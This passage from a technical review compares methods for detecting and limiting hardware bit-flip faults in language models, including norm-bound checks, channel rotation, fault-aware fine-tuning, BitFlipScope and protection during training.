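Altenbernd and colleagues test a simpler check, which computes a limit from the numbers being multiplied. Each output of a linear layer is the product of an input vector a and a weight vector b, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that

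|a · b| ≤ ‖a‖ × ‖b‖

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a = (3, 4) and b = (1, 2), the output is 11 and the limit is 5 × 2.24 = 11.2. An output of 500 would prove that something had gone wrong. To save memory, the method uses the largest input norm and the largest weight norm to set one limit for the whole layer.

The limit is usually much looser than in this example. If two vectors each contain 4,096 entries of size 1 with random signs, their dot product typically has a magnitude of around 64, but the limit is 4,096. The check therefore mainly finds errors in the high exponent bits.

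Altenbernd and colleagues compared the norm-bound check with a more precise checksum method by injecting between 1 and 256 bit flips into the outputs of ordinary linear layers in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The norm-bound check retained 99% of the checksum method's ability to detect faults, and neither method raised a false alarm in fault-free runs. The check added less than 5% to the running time, compared with about 6 to 13% for checksums. These figures exclude the time needed to compute the limits, which Altenbernd and colleagues measured separately.

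The norm-bound check worked much less well on the router of Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, where it retained only 55% of the checksum method's ability to detect faults. The router selects which of eight subnetworks process each token, so even a small error can change the selection.

Ranger's bounds come from earlier inputs and may not fit a new one, whereas a norm bound always fits the current input and needs no profiling. When a value exceeds the norm bound, the check raises an alarm instead of changing the value, so the system has to repeat the calculation. However, if a bit flip enlarges a stored weight before the system computes the weight norm, the bound grows too, so the inequality still holds and the check misses the error. Computing the norms once from clean weights would avoid this problem and save time.

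#### Spreading outliers across channels

Rotated Robustness is applied before any fault occurs, to reduce the damage that a faulty weight can do. An error of ΔW in a weight that multiplies an activation x changes the output by x × ΔW. With a scale of 0.01, flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight changes it by 1.28. The resulting output error is about 0.26 if the activation is 0.2, but about 180 if the activation is 141. Liu and Chen traced three cases in which a single flipped bit ruined a model, and all three involved a channel with unusually large activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, one such flip raised perplexity from 6.13 to 428,000.

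The method mixes the channels so that no single weight meets the whole outlier. It multiplies the activations X by a matrix Q and the weights W by the transpose of Q:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so the result stays the same apart from small differences when the new weights are rounded back to 8 bits. For two channels, the mixing turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), so an outlier (10, 0) becomes (7.07, 7.07). Repeating this step across 2,048 channels spreads an outlier over all of them, and each receives about 1/45 of its size. The activation of 141 then contributes about 3.1 to each channel, and the same weight error of 1.28 turns that contribution into an output error of about 4 instead of 180.

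Liu and Chen flipped bits in four models at a rate of 3 × 10^-4, with 1,000 runs per model. With this protection, perplexity never exceeded 100. The result is convincing for Qwen2.5-7B, which failed 34 times without protection. The other three models failed only once or twice without it, so their zero failures with protection are weak evidence that it works. However, their worst perplexity also improved greatly, falling from 934 to 6.4 for Llama-2-7B.

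QuaRot, an existing rotation method for compressing models, protected against random flips as well as Rotated Robustness did, so the main advantage of Rotated Robustness is speed. It added 5.2 to 14.1% to the time needed to read a prompt, compared with 13.9 to 68.2% for QuaRot. It also protected the smallest models better against deliberately chosen flips. With Rotated Robustness, six of the eight models tested stayed below a perplexity of 100 after 100 chosen flips, while unprotected models exceeded that perplexity after 2 to 18 flips.

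Combining rotation with clamping could allow a tighter bound, because rotation spreads out the outliers and so probably lowers the largest normal activation in a layer. Liu and Chen didn't test this combination. Their experiments covered only the INT8 weights of linear layers, so they don't show how their method handles arithmetic faults or flips in the embeddings, normalisation parameters and quantisation scales.

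### Is fault-aware fine-tuning too expensive?

Xie and colleagues reject fault-aware fine-tuning because they think it takes too much computation for language models, but they don't measure how much it takes. A rough estimate suggests that their judgement is too broad. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^18 operations. A GPU running at 150 trillion operations per second would finish in about eight hours. Running each batch once with faults and once without, as Stutz and colleagues did, would double that to about 16 hours.

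By comparison, Sun and colleagues needed up to 217.5 GPU-hours to profile a model of this size or smaller. It is uncertain whether 100 million tokens would be enough. McCourt and colleagues found that training with faults can require extra text, so the compute needed could be several times higher.

Small adapters, like the correction matrices for resistive memory, reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning. Two such matrices of width 8 have 0.4% as many parameters as a 4,096 × 4,096 layer. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* applies this idea to language models on analog chips, so retraining is not always impractical. But analog errors are mostly small, and a digital accelerator would still need a bound or a NaN check.

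Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding of weights to a few bits, and Ko and colleagues note that models generally need it below 8 bits. A developer who already trains a model this way could also flip bits in the rounded weights during the same steps. Stutz and colleagues did this with image classifiers, so their results support the method but don't show how well it would work on a language model.

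The objection is much stronger for chip-specific retraining. Retraining a model once for each of 16,384 GPUs, at eight GPU-hours per run, would take about 131,000 GPU-hours, and a model with 405 billion parameters would need 58 times as much computation per run. Retraining is also too slow to respond to a new fault while users are waiting.

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) offers a faster response to corrupted weights. It looks for the damaged block by making each block's contribution slightly stronger or weaker and measuring how much the model's prediction error changes. A block that causes an unusually large change is probably faulty, and the system can then reduce its influence. Testing eight strengths for each of 32 blocks takes 256 evaluations and no training. If a clean copy of the model is available, the method can instead find and restore the exact weights that were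 corrupted.

### Faults during training

A hardware fault during training can corrupt the model's weights, and the corruption can remain after the hardware recovers. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that errors in queries and keys barely changed the training loss at first but left the largest differences at the end, while errors in values and MLP layers caused bigger jumps that mostly faded. Their protection computes queries and keys twice, checks for unusual growth in the hidden state, and multiplies the loss by 2^15 while computing gradients, which makes exponent flips less likely to enlarge the gradients. When they corrupted 100,000 numbers at almost every training step, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B failed to train without protection. With protection, the models' final perplexity was about 0.17 higher than after fault-free training, and running time increased by 1.65%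 for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen. Xia, Xu and colleagues assumed in these tests that a second computation would be correct. However, permanent faults caused every silent incident that Lei and colleagues caught, and repeating a step on a GPU with such a fault may reproduce the error. A real cluster would therefore also need a way to identify and remove the faulty device.
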